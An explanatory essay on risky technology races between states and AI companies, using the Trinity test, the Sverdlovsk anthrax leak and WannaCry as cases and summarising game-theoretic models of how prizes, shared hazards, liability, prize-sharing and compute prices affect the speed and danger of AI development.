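# Risky technology races between great powers: why states deploy before it is safe, and what could slow them

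## Private gains and shared dangers

A technology race is a contest to be the first to master and use a new technology, rather than to build more of an existing weapon. The race for the atomic bomb in the Second World War is the standard historical case, and the United States and China now compete in a similar way over artificial intelligence (AI). Such races are dangerous because the state that deploys first keeps most of the benefit, while an accident can harm its rival and countries that took no part. Researchers who model these races define a disaster as an unintended outcome of deployment that harms all the racers, such as an accidental war or an escaped pathogen. The disaster risk of a race is the probability that it ends in a disaster. This can be much higher than the risk of any one deployment, since a race may include several.

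### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met in secret at Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the heat of the explosion would do to the air. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If fusion supplied energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, about the possibility. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded they needed further experiments to confirm that no such runaway could happen.

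Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, made the first estimate and found the reaction extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski followed with a fuller calculation, and in 1946 he, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report, which compared how fast fusion would produce energy with how fast the air would lose it. Fusion heats the nuclei, which pass some of that energy to electrons, and the electrons radiate it away as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they estimated it from the size of the nuclei. Even so, they found that the air would always lose energy faster than fusion produced it. The margin narrowed at higher temperatures, which left some worry about the much larger bombs to come. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the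 reaction, and Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion was less likely than the 1946 calculation had assumed.

Two of the main papers on technology races, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), seem to overstate how long physicists feared that the first atomic bomb could end the world. Both describe the physicists as worried right up to the Trinity test, which the United States carried out on 16 July 1945. But Bethe said in a 1991 interview, later published by the journalist Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that it was "absolutely clear" before the test that nothing of the kind would happen. His own fear that morning was that a component he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle. The Los Alamos historian Carr (2021), in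 *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, agrees that Bethe and Konopinski had ruled out the idea, and treats Enrico Fermi's offer of bets on the end of the world as a joke. Bethe's account needs some caution, because he was speaking 46 years later and partly about his own calculations, and the experimental data did not yet exist at the time of the test.

The precise odds often quoted with the story are even less trustworthy. They come from a 1959 interview in which Compton reportedly said he had approved the test after learning that the chance of catastrophe was slightly below a threshold. Horgan gives that threshold as one in three million. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, gives it as three in a million, which is nine times as high. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. Bethe thought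 the interviewer had completely misunderstood Compton.

So the government probably did not knowingly risk the planet, but who checked the danger is more troubling. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that wartime secrecy ruled out external review, that the scientists' own country stood to gain from a finding of safety, and that a handful of people in one nation decided on behalf of everyone. He compares this with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, where Los Alamos predicted a yield of 5 megatons and got three times as much because its scientists had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. The comparison is a little unfair, since Bravo needed an accurate number, whereas the ignition question only required showing that a quantity stayed within a limit under pessimistic assumptions. But the Bravo scientists overlooked a reaction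 entirely, and generous margins on the reactions scientists have considered don't protect against that.

Time pressure did shape the Trinity test in a more ordinary way. The project had started because Germany was thought, wrongly, to be making progress towards a bomb, and Germany had surrendered in May. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, still insisted on testing on 16 July, because President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether the weapon worked. According to Carr, firing at 4:00 a.m. in a rainstorm would have brought concentrated fallout down on the surrounding area, while postponing the test would have sent Truman into the first day of talks without an answer. The leaders waited about ninety minutes for the rain to pass, accepting that more local people would be awake to see the flash. An evacuation party of 144 soldiers stood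 by.

This is a small instance of what the race literature calls the safety-performance trade-off, the choice between a version of a technology that is more likely to win and one that is less likely to cause a disaster. At Trinity, safety took only ninety minutes, but the more interesting cases are those in which it means losing the race.

### Two reasons to hurry

A state can cut corners on safety because it ignores harm to others. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. The deployment externality is the part of the expected harm from using a technology that falls on others, which the deployer therefore leaves out of its decision. A state can also cut corners because it fears what happens if its rival wins the race. The key quantity here is enmity, which is how bad a rival's safe win would be for the state, relative to the harm of a disaster or the value of winning. For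 example, the United States would mind a British success much less than a Russian one.

A small example shows how the two motives work together. Two states can each deploy a new weapon or wait. If only one deploys, it gains 10 and its rival loses 12. If both deploy, each is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 12, so each expects (10 − 12)/2 = −1 from the contest. One deployment brings a 10% chance of disaster, and two independent deployments bring a 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% chance. Let D be each state's loss from a disaster, on top of anything it gains or loses in the contest. The expected result is then 10 − 0.1D for a state that deploys alone, −12 − 0.1D for a state that waits while its rival deploys, and −1 − 0.19D for each state if both deploy.

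| Expected payoff to one state | D = 60 | D = 110 | D = 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It deploys, rival waits | 4 | −1 | −3 |
| It waits, rival deploys | −18 | −23 | −25 |
| Both deploy | −12.4 | −21.9 | −25.7 |
| Better choice if rival waits | deploy | wait | wait |
| Better choice if rival deploys | deploy | deploy | wait |

When the harm from a disaster is 60, each state does better by deploying whatever its rival does (4 rather than 0 if the rival waits, and −12.4 rather than −18 if it deploys). Both therefore deploy and end up at −12.4, though each would have got 0 if both had waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual deployment is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. An unenforced promise to wait would not prevent this, because each side gains by breaking it.

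At 110, a state now prefers to wait if it expects its rival to wait, but still prefers to deploy if it expects its rival to deploy. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two equilibria, one in which both states wait and one in which both deploy, and which one they reach depends on what each believes about the other. An agreement to wait would be self-enforcing, because either side would leave itself worse off by breaking it. Each state needs confidence that the other will wait, and verification, the means by which one side checks that the other is keeping an agreement, can do much to provide it.

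At D = 130, each state waits whatever the other does. Deploying against a waiting rival is worthwhile as long as 10 exceeds 0.1D, or up to D = 100. Against a rival that deploys, deploying too improves the contest payoff by 11 and adds nine percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile as long as 11 exceeds 0.09D, or up to about D = 122. Between 100 and 122, only fear of losing can start the race.

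We can also remove each motive in turn. If D stays at 60 but being beaten costs nothing, so that the 12 becomes 0, the externality alone still leads a state to deploy against a waiting rival. The deploying state expects 4 and the rival −6, leaving the pair jointly worse off than if both had waited. Only one state deploys, since the other now does slightly better by staying out (−6 against −6.4). If the 12 is restored and each state counts its rival's disaster losses as fully as its own, deploying first scores −2, so neither would begin. Yet a state convinced that its rival will deploy would still follow, because deploying scores −23.8 and waiting scores −24. Fear can therefore keep a race going even between states that take full account of the harm a disaster would do to both.

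The example assumes that the two deployments go wrong independently, but the danger Teller raised in 1942 depended on a fact of nature. If he had been right, any bomb would have caused the disaster, including a German one, as Ord notes. A second deployment would then add nothing to the risk, so holding back against a rival certain to deploy would not make anyone safer, however terrible the disaster. Compton later recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi slavery than to run a chance of ending mankind, but that reasoning works only if the Nazis hold back too.

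### Harm from state programmes

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military microbiology facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. More than a decade later Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the event from grave markers, autopsy notes, interviews with families and archived wind readings. They traced 77 victims, 66 of whom died. Most had lived or worked in a strip about 4 km long running downwind from the facility, and livestock died along the same line as far as 50 km away. By their estimate the escaped spores weighed somewhere between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. A review by Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, puts the cause down to a clogged exhaust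 filter that someone removed and did not replace, and notes witness claims of about 105 deaths. (Emery-Xu and colleagues use the outbreak as an example of race risk but date it to April 1982, three years too late.)

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* identifies the Sverdlovsk anthrax release as the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons programme since the treaty banning such weapons took effect in 1975, though it treats several others as near-certain. Sverdlovsk is limited evidence of shared danger because anthrax does not pass from person to person and the people who died were Soviet citizens. A contagious agent could have spread to other countries. The influenza strain that spread worldwide from 1977 probably came from a laboratory, but Dhawan and colleagues connect it with vaccine work rather than weapons.

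Computer weapons have certainly crossed borders. The US National Security Agency built a hacking tool around a flaw in Microsoft's Windows software, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it online, as Fortune (2017) reported. On 12 May 2017, criminals' ransomware called WannaCry, which exploited the same flaw, hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into the damage to Britain's National Health Service. The health service was not a specific target. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling software flaws and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. If anything, the comparison understates the problem, because stolen code is already a working weapon, whereas someone who steals the design of a physical weapon still has to build it,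 as Stafford and colleagues observe.

In the remaining case, President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe in advance to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded a NATO country, so that they could act even if they lost contact with Washington. Stafford and colleagues, drawing on the journalist Eric Schlosser, report that he knew this raised the chance of "something foolish down the chain of command" setting off an unintended war. He kept the decision secret, so it could not have been meant to deter an attack. Its purpose was to improve the odds of winning a war, and the Soviet Union and everyone within reach of the fallout carried part of the risk. This case illustrates the trade-off most clearly of the three, though nothing went wrong, so it is evidence only of the risk.

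### Arms build-ups, patent races and technology races

In a build-up of existing arms, the technology stays fixed and states decide how much of it to own. The main dangers are war and wasted money. Evidence that build-ups lead to war is mixed, and some studies find the link only for certain kinds of build-up. A technology race adds a danger that comes from the technology itself, even if nobody attacks. Winning may also shift power suddenly, which makes the outcome awkward to model as bargaining over how to divide a benefit. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states control the technology's danger more directly than they control the outbreak of war. A government can slow its biological research, or forbid publication of the riskiest parts, without stopping it.

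The literature on arms races left most of this out. Stafford and colleagues point out that its models seldom track anything that accumulates from one period to the next, although accumulation is central to an arms race. James Fearon's 2011 model includes growing stockpiles, but they grow without any element of chance, whereas research succeeds or stalls unpredictably. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe (2016) model a state trying to master a new weapon, but its opponent only tries to stop it and does not race.

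Patent-race models, which economists built for firms competing to invent something first, come closer. Discoveries arrive at uncertain times, the first to finish takes the prize, and the models track each competitor's progress. They show that when the leader is far ahead in technical knowledge, the gap can discourage the laggard, the racer that is behind, and make it give up. But in much of this work, the loss to society is the money that losing firms spend on research. The models leave out the central decision in a risky technology race, which is whether to use a half-understood technology now or wait for further research to make it safer, given that a mistake would also hurt the competitor.

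The few models that include this decision are recent, and they leave out different things. Stafford and colleagues let states learn over time and choose each period whether to deploy or wait, but assume that each knows how far the other has got. That is a strong assumption, given how secretive both the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological programme were. Emery-Xu and colleagues focus on secrecy, but to do so they reduce the race to a single choice of how much to invest in safety. They also allow for luck, unlike the first formal AI race model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the term "decisiveness" for how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning.

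## How much haste comes from the prize and how much from the shared harm

A government that wants to slow a race needs to know whether the harm that falls on others or the fear of losing does more to drive it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of both motives in a race between three AI companies. The estimates depend on assumed inputs, so how the two motives interact matters more than their exact size.

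### The cost of a month's delay

In Gan's model, each of three companies decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. The race starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that does less capability research finishes later, but it reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, each keeps a business of fixed value and one also wins a prize, which companies that finish earlier are more likely to win. Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets the same capability research share for all three companies, chosen to maximize their combined payoff.

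Suppose the three companies are level and one considers arriving a month later. Gan assumes a discount rate of 0.25% a month, so waiting reduces the company's expected stake by 0.25%. Its chance of the prize also drops from 33.3% to about 31.7%, and because the prize makes up half of everything at stake, the company loses roughly another 2.5%. The delay makes a catastrophe less likely, but two thirds of that benefit goes to its rivals. A single company will therefore accept the delay only if the lower risk is worth at least 3 × 2.75% = 8.25% of one company's stake to the three together. Under the common rule, all three arrive a month later and their chances of the prize don't change, so the lower risk has to be worth only 0.25% of its own stake to each company.

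With N companies, a monthly discount rate r and a prize that makes up a share π of the total value, the racing hurdle is

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π.

κ measures how decisive a head start is. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ. When κ = 0.075, discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality contributes 0.50, and the contest contributes 7.5.

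The externality matters more than these figures suggest. A company that ignores two thirds of the benefit of caution triples the weight of every reason to hurry, including the prize. If each company counted all the harm its own research adds, the hurdle would fall from 8.25% to 2.75%, a much larger drop than half a point.

| Gan's three companies | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
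|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25 | 50% | 75% |
| Each bears all the harm its research adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

The race takes 18 months, and the common rule would stretch it to 69.

The middle rows correspond to two policies. Liability would make companies bear the harm they cause, though a government would have to charge for the risk in advance, through a tax or compulsory insurance, because nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the industry. It would remove the externality and leave the contest. Splitting the prize equally would remove the contest and leave the externality. In the table, sharing closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, and liability closes 61%. (The two overlap, since each weakens the effect of the other motive.)

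The ranking reverses if the technology is less dangerous. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also fits the model to a 25% chance. At 25%, sharing closes 69% of the gap and liability closes 80%.

This happens because Gan does not measure the strength of the contest. He assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and attributes to the contest whatever discounting and the externality cannot explain. When a month of delay adds less safety, less of the haste is left for the contest to explain. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the externality explain all of it. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of 5 to 10%, although those estimates are not specific to development at full speed. So the finding that the prize drives most of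 the haste holds only for someone who already thinks the race is very dangerous.

Gan's externality also counts only harm to the other companies. Suppose that a catastrophe did ten times as much harm to the rest of the world as to the three companies together, and that each company had to bear its share of that harm too. By the same arithmetic, its hurdle would fall to 2.75/11 = 0.25%, the same as under the common rule, even with the prize unchanged. A common rule that counted the world's losses would be slower still. Liability looks weaker than sharing in the table partly because the table leaves out most of the potential victims.

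### More racers

Going from two companies to four raises Gan's hurdle from 5.0% to 10.6% a month and the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 81%. Each added company gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the total danger that each company takes into account.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result in a different way. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm must choose between speed and safety. When the industry's total resources stay fixed but are divided among more firms, the firms put more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster when it does.

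Above a critical number of firms, the race continues even though the firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision and leaves only the fear of coming second. That claim is too strong when an extra project adds to the danger, as the second deployment did in the two-state example above.

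*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of racers. In its model, a race is most dangerous with two racers and becomes safer as more join. A disaster happens if the boldest racer crosses an unknown threshold, so a newcomer adds no danger unless it is bolder than everyone else. The harm to each racer from a disaster doesn't depend on how many others suffer it. But the reward for boldness shrinks as racers join, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a crowded contest. With N equal racers, the reward is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 1/4 for two, 2/9 for three and 9/100 for ten. If the contest is highly decisive and the prize is worth a tenth of the harm a disaster would do to a racer, Polborn's formula gives a 42% chance of disaster with two racers, 39% with three and 21% with ten. These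 figures are for the safest equilibrium in each case. There is always another equilibrium in which every racer is totally reckless.

The disagreement is about how the dangers add up. Gan also tries a version in which each company's hazard stays the same as others join. The pressure from the contest then peaks at three companies, much as Polborn's argument would suggest, but total risk keeps rising up to five because every new company adds its own chance of an accident. Polborn's assumption suits a danger like the one Teller raised, where nature sets a single limit, while Gan's suits accidents like the Sverdlovsk leak, which each programme can have separately. Whether a third entrant would make things worse for two great powers depends on which kind of danger they face.

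In all the models, going from one developer to two does harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that development never stops earlier under competition than under a monopolist. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their model may also apply to the United States and China.

### Sharing the winnings

Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise to donate a large part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that model, a larger lead leaves more room for caution. When the racers know each other's strength, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

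For example, if the lead is 0.2 and each company considers a rival's win half as bad as a disaster, enmity is 0.5 and the winner avoids disaster with probability 0.2/0.5 = 40%. If both companies have pledged half the prize to causes they consider 40% as bad as a disaster, and so slightly better than a rival's win, the difference between winning and losing narrows. Bova and colleagues show that the pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where τ is the pledged share and d is how bad the donation is relative to a disaster. Here enmity falls to 0.5 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.3125, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 64%.

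The winner gains too, because a safe win, though now worth 0.8 instead of 1, is so much more likely that the expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.51. A pledge of about 71% would remove the risk and raise the payoff to 0.71. A leader already far enough ahead to be perfectly safe would only lose by joining. Bova and colleagues find that companies otherwise have more reason to join as the race becomes more dangerous.

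These results depend on safety responding very strongly to enmity. Sharing the prize also reduces the risk in Gan's model, but by less. Dividing half the prize equally would halve the contest part, which would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

A company might also refuse to sign and let the others make the sacrifice. To prevent this, Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined. A winner that breaks its promise is harder to deal with, because a company with such profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

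### The price of computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that whether making computing power more expensive slows a race and makes it safer depends on the technology. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance grows as X_p^β, where X_p is the computing power spent on it. The odds that a developer avoids disaster vary as X_s^α × p^(−θ), where X_s is the computing power spent on safety, p is performance, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe.

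If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, these odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, they fall by about 16% when θ is 1.5 and rise by about 19% when θ is 0.5. Cheaper computing power lets developers buy more for both purposes, so it reduces safety in the first case and improves it in the second. When developers are identical, a higher price for computing power improves safety only if θ exceeds α/β. Jensen and colleagues had some evidence on how performance scales with computing power but much less on how safety does, so it is hard to tell which case applies.

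Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give a different reason to doubt that scarcity helps. In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. In a small field, UChicago Harris reports, extra resources can let developers spend more on safety.

Jensen and colleagues find that a small subsidy to a single developer can intensify the race, while a very large one makes it safe, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful and still win. The second result assumes that the favoured developer wants only to win. If it valued higher performance for its own sake, it would keep pushing performance higher. Helping the more cautious developer can also backfire, since the less cautious one may take more risks to keep up. These results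 come from solving the model at many test points, not from a general proof.

Paying for safety research directly reduces risk, but racers cancel some of the benefit by speeding up, which economists call risk compensation. If all three companies in Gan's model had to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, they would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. The same 25% under a common rule would bring it to 4%. Faster racing would also cancel between a quarter and a third of the gain from more productive safety research. This is also why Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord of September 2026, in which AI companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed.

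### From companies to states

The reasons for haste carry over to states fairly well. The externality is larger than in Gan's model, because there are many more foreigners than rival companies. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion model of two countries, strategic control replaces the commercial prize. The contest may well be fiercer between states, because a losing company in Gan's model keeps its business, while a losing state may fear for its security.

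The remedies carry over less well. No court can make a great power pay for the risk it imposes on others, and no authority above both powers can tax them or choose which one to subsidize. Each government can regulate its own companies, but as Jensen and colleagues note, it may hold back from regulating them to beat foreign competitors.

Strict regulation at home can even make the world less safe. In Gan's companion model, a laggard country keeps racing six months behind the leader. If the leader's companies adopted the common rule from the table, the laggard would overtake them after about 14 months. If they instead developed AI at the best steady pace that keeps the lead, the chance of catastrophe worldwide would be 57%, with 33 percentage points coming from the laggard. A proposed ceiling on monthly risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% when the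 laggard is ignored, but raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable, which gives the laggard time to build an equally dangerous system with less safety knowledge.

In principle, two states could agree to share the winnings without a court, and they could copy the rule that a pledge takes effect only when everyone has joined. But they would have to divide military and political power as well as money, and the winner would have to honour the bargain when its rival was least able to enforce it.

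## When a state deploys before the technology is safe

In Gan's models the racers choose how fast to develop AI. States must also decide whether to use what they have developed or wait until they understand it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models that decision. In the model, making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely, and a race can be more dangerous when one state is behind than when the two are level.

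### Wait or deploy

Two states each have technical knowledge at level 1, 2 or 3. In every period, they see each other's level and decide simultaneously whether to wait or deploy. A state at level 2 can deploy a powerful version of the technology, which is at the limit of its knowledge, or a basic version that it understands better. A state at level 1 can build only the basic version, which is already at the limit of its knowledge. If the period ends without a winner or a disaster, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and they choose again. Level 3 is complete mastery. A state that reaches it alone wins without danger, and if both reach it together, each has an equal chance of winning.

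A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing, for example because the weapon fails or the rival has a defence against it. Deploying at the limit of a state's knowledge carries the full deployment risk, while deploying the basic version from level 2 carries the lower partial deployment risk. If the two states deploy different versions, the more powerful one takes effect first, and the other takes effect only if the first neither wins the race nor causes a disaster. If they deploy the same version, the order is random. A state therefore has a reason to deploy besides wanting to win, because deploying may end the race before a careless rival causes a disaster.

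A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, a number between 0 and 1. Losing is therefore always better than a disaster, so the model does not apply to a government that would prefer annihilation to its rival's dominance.

In the paper's main illustration, the basic version achieves nothing 50% of the time and the powerful version achieves nothing 5% of the time. When deployed from level 2, the basic version causes a disaster 5% of the time and so wins 45% of the time. If the full deployment risk is 17%, the powerful version wins 78% of the time. A laggard that deploys from level 1 has a 33% chance of winning when its turn comes and the same 17% chance of causing a disaster. Each state has a 25% chance of moving up a level at the end of a period.

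Stafford and colleagues look for equilibria in which both states follow the same rule and respond only to current knowledge levels. Where several exist, they report the one with the lowest disaster risk, so their results describe the best case. Real rivals might end up in a riskier equilibrium, especially when the temptation to deploy is moderate, because each will then hold back only if it expects the other to do the same.

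### How safer technology can raise the risk

Suppose enmity is 0.3, one state is at level 2, and the other is at level 1. Solving the model with the settings above gives these results for three values of the full deployment risk.

| Full deployment risk | What the states do | Disaster risk of the race |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Both deploy at the limit of their knowledge | 17% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the basic version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the powerful version | 9% |
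| 25% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the basic version | 4% |

The disaster risk falls abruptly when the full deployment risk passes about 17%, and again at about 20%. Between those points, the states keep making the same choices, so a more dangerous technology makes a disaster more likely (the direct effect). At each of the two points, the technology becomes dangerous enough that a state stops using it, which is risk compensation in reverse, and the disaster risk drops.

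At a 17% risk, the laggard stops gambling, because losing would lower its payoff by only 0.3 and waiting leaves some chance of catching up. The leader then has less reason to hurry and can use the basic version. At 20%, the powerful version becomes too dangerous even for two states that are level, and the leader stops deploying the basic version too. The basic version is no more dangerous than before, but the leader's main reason not to wait was that the laggard might catch up and both would then deploy the powerful version. If both would be careful in a tie, the leader can wait for mastery.

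The table shows that if engineers reduced the full deployment risk from 25% to 16%, the disaster risk would rise from 4% to 17%. Both states would be worse off, with the leader's expected payoff falling from −0.10 to −0.18 and the laggard's from −0.27 to −0.41. Further improvement would lower the disaster risk, but not back to 4%. Even if engineers made the powerful version as safe as the basic one, with a 5% chance of disaster, both states would deploy at once and the disaster risk would be just over 5%.

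Greater enmity raises the danger but makes this kind of safety research more useful. With enmity at 0.6, both states deploy at the limit of their knowledge until the full deployment risk reaches about 30%, when the disaster risk is about a third. Safety improvements are then more likely to reach states that would have deployed anyway. If the states are holding back, an improvement can still make the race more dangerous, but one that brings the full deployment risk below about 7.5% makes it safer. At an enmity of 0.3, no improvement to the powerful version alone would make the race safer if the states were holding back. In this model more enmity never makes a race safer, and Stafford and colleagues conclude that reducing it is always a good idea.

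They prove that risk can rise in this way when the states are level, but rely on numerical calculations over a wide range of settings when one state leads. Gan's companies also sped up when safety improved, but that cancelled only part of the benefit. The states here can lose all of it because they choose between a few distinct versions, so a small safety improvement can change their behaviour sharply. A finer range of versions would probably make these changes more gradual, but it is less clear that it would stop safety improvements from raising risk.

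Risk compensation also requires that the danger was deterring someone. If the shared catastrophe doesn't affect either side's decision, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues, making the technology safer won't lead states to do anything they weren't already doing, and safety research simply helps. The practical question is therefore whether states are avoiding a particular technology because they consider it too dangerous.

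Stafford and colleagues write that, as of 2022, the major military powers had not fielded fully autonomous weapons because they feared killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident. A partial improvement in reliability might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough while serious risks remained. They suggest that researchers should sometimes keep an incremental safety advance to themselves, or at least from a rival power, until it is large enough to reduce the danger substantially. This advice is risky when researchers do not know how close a government is to deploying, because withholding the advance from a state that deploys anyway makes a disaster more likely.

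Their other suggestion, to work on the safety of the less powerful version, looks better. In the first row of the table, both states deploy at their limits and the disaster risk is 17%. If researchers reduced the partial deployment risk from 5% to 1% and left the powerful version alone, the leader would switch to the less powerful version, the laggard would wait, and the disaster risk would fall below 2%. The states would be responding to incentives, as they did when the other improvement backfired, but this time they would move towards the safer option.

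### The frustrated laggard

Stafford and colleagues argue that the most dangerous competitor in a race is often one that is behind but not hopelessly so. A competitor level with its rival can hope to win without cutting corners, and one far behind gives up, but one slightly behind may see cutting corners as its only chance. In the model, a laggard that deploys must do so at the limit of its knowledge. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance more safely.

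Whether it gambles depends on enmity and on what the paper calls low-tech performance. This is the probability that deploying the basic version ends the race, in victory or disaster. If e is enmity, L is low-tech performance and δ₁ is the partial deployment risk, the product e × L defines three regions:

- If eL is at most 2δ₁, both states wait until one masters the technology, and there is no disaster risk.
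- If eL is above 2δ₁ but no higher than a threshold τ, the race is riskier when the states are level.
- If eL is above τ, the race is riskier when one of them is behind.

Stafford and colleagues prove this for cases where the partial deployment risk is low, the full deployment risk is intermediate, and research is either slow enough or fast enough. The threshold τ depends on those other settings.

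The first boundary comes from comparing waiting with deploying the basic version. If two level states both wait, they are equally likely to lose, so each expects −e/2, where e is enmity. If one deploys instead, the race ends immediately with probability L, the low-tech performance, which spares that state the expected loss of e/2. But deploying also causes a disaster, a loss of 1, with probability δ₁, the partial deployment risk. Deploying is therefore worthwhile only if L × e/2 exceeds δ₁, or eL exceeds 2δ₁. With δ₁ = 0.01 and L = 0.125, there is no disaster risk as long as enmity is at most 0.02/0.125 = 0.16.

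The other regions differ greatly in how much they matter. The paper's chart assumes a full deployment risk of 11%, a powerful version that ends the race a quarter of the time, and a 1% chance of moving up a level each period. With low-tech performance at 0.125, solving the model for three levels of enmity gives:

| Enmity | Disaster risk with a laggard | Disaster risk when level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
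| 0.50 | 7.48% | 7.51% |
| 0.95 | 45% | 7.5% |

In the middle row the tie is riskier, as the proposition states, but by too little to matter. In the last row, being behind makes the race six times as dangerous. The laggard begins to gamble when enmity reaches about 0.9.

That is extreme desperation. Each time its turn comes, this laggard has a 1.5% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster that hurts it too. It accepts those odds because it regards losing as nearly as bad as the disaster. A more capable laggard would deploy at lower enmity, but even at the highest low-tech performance these settings allow, just under 0.15, enmity has to reach about 0.74. A government would have to consider its rival's victory about three quarters as bad as, say, an accidental nuclear war. Some leaders may believe that, but the result is a reason to worry about very hostile rivals, not about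 laggards in general.

For such rivals, the most dangerous time may come when a distant laggard starts to catch up, because it can gamble on deploying unsafe technology before it can compete safely. Outsiders could then reduce the risk by helping the laggard draw level or by helping the leader pull further ahead, as export controls on advanced chips might do. Stafford and colleagues are wary of both approaches and think reducing enmity or discouraging both sides from deploying may work better.

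The argument also requires that the laggard's programme can cause a disaster of its own, even while it is behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, disaster strikes when the most advanced technology crosses an unknown threshold, so a rival slightly behind adds no risk, however reckless it is, unless it takes the lead.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Stafford and colleagues test whether their results hold under three changes to the model. First, they assume that a disaster harms only the state that caused it. Haste often does most of its harm at home. For example, more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, when the US military was changing its aircraft rapidly. Under this assumption, a state no longer has to end the race early to protect itself from a rival's mistakes. But fear of losing still leads it to cut corners, and both main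 results hold.

The results are largely similar without the assumption that complete mastery is perfectly safe, which had given the states a strong reason to wait. When enmity and low-tech performance are high, a large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie.

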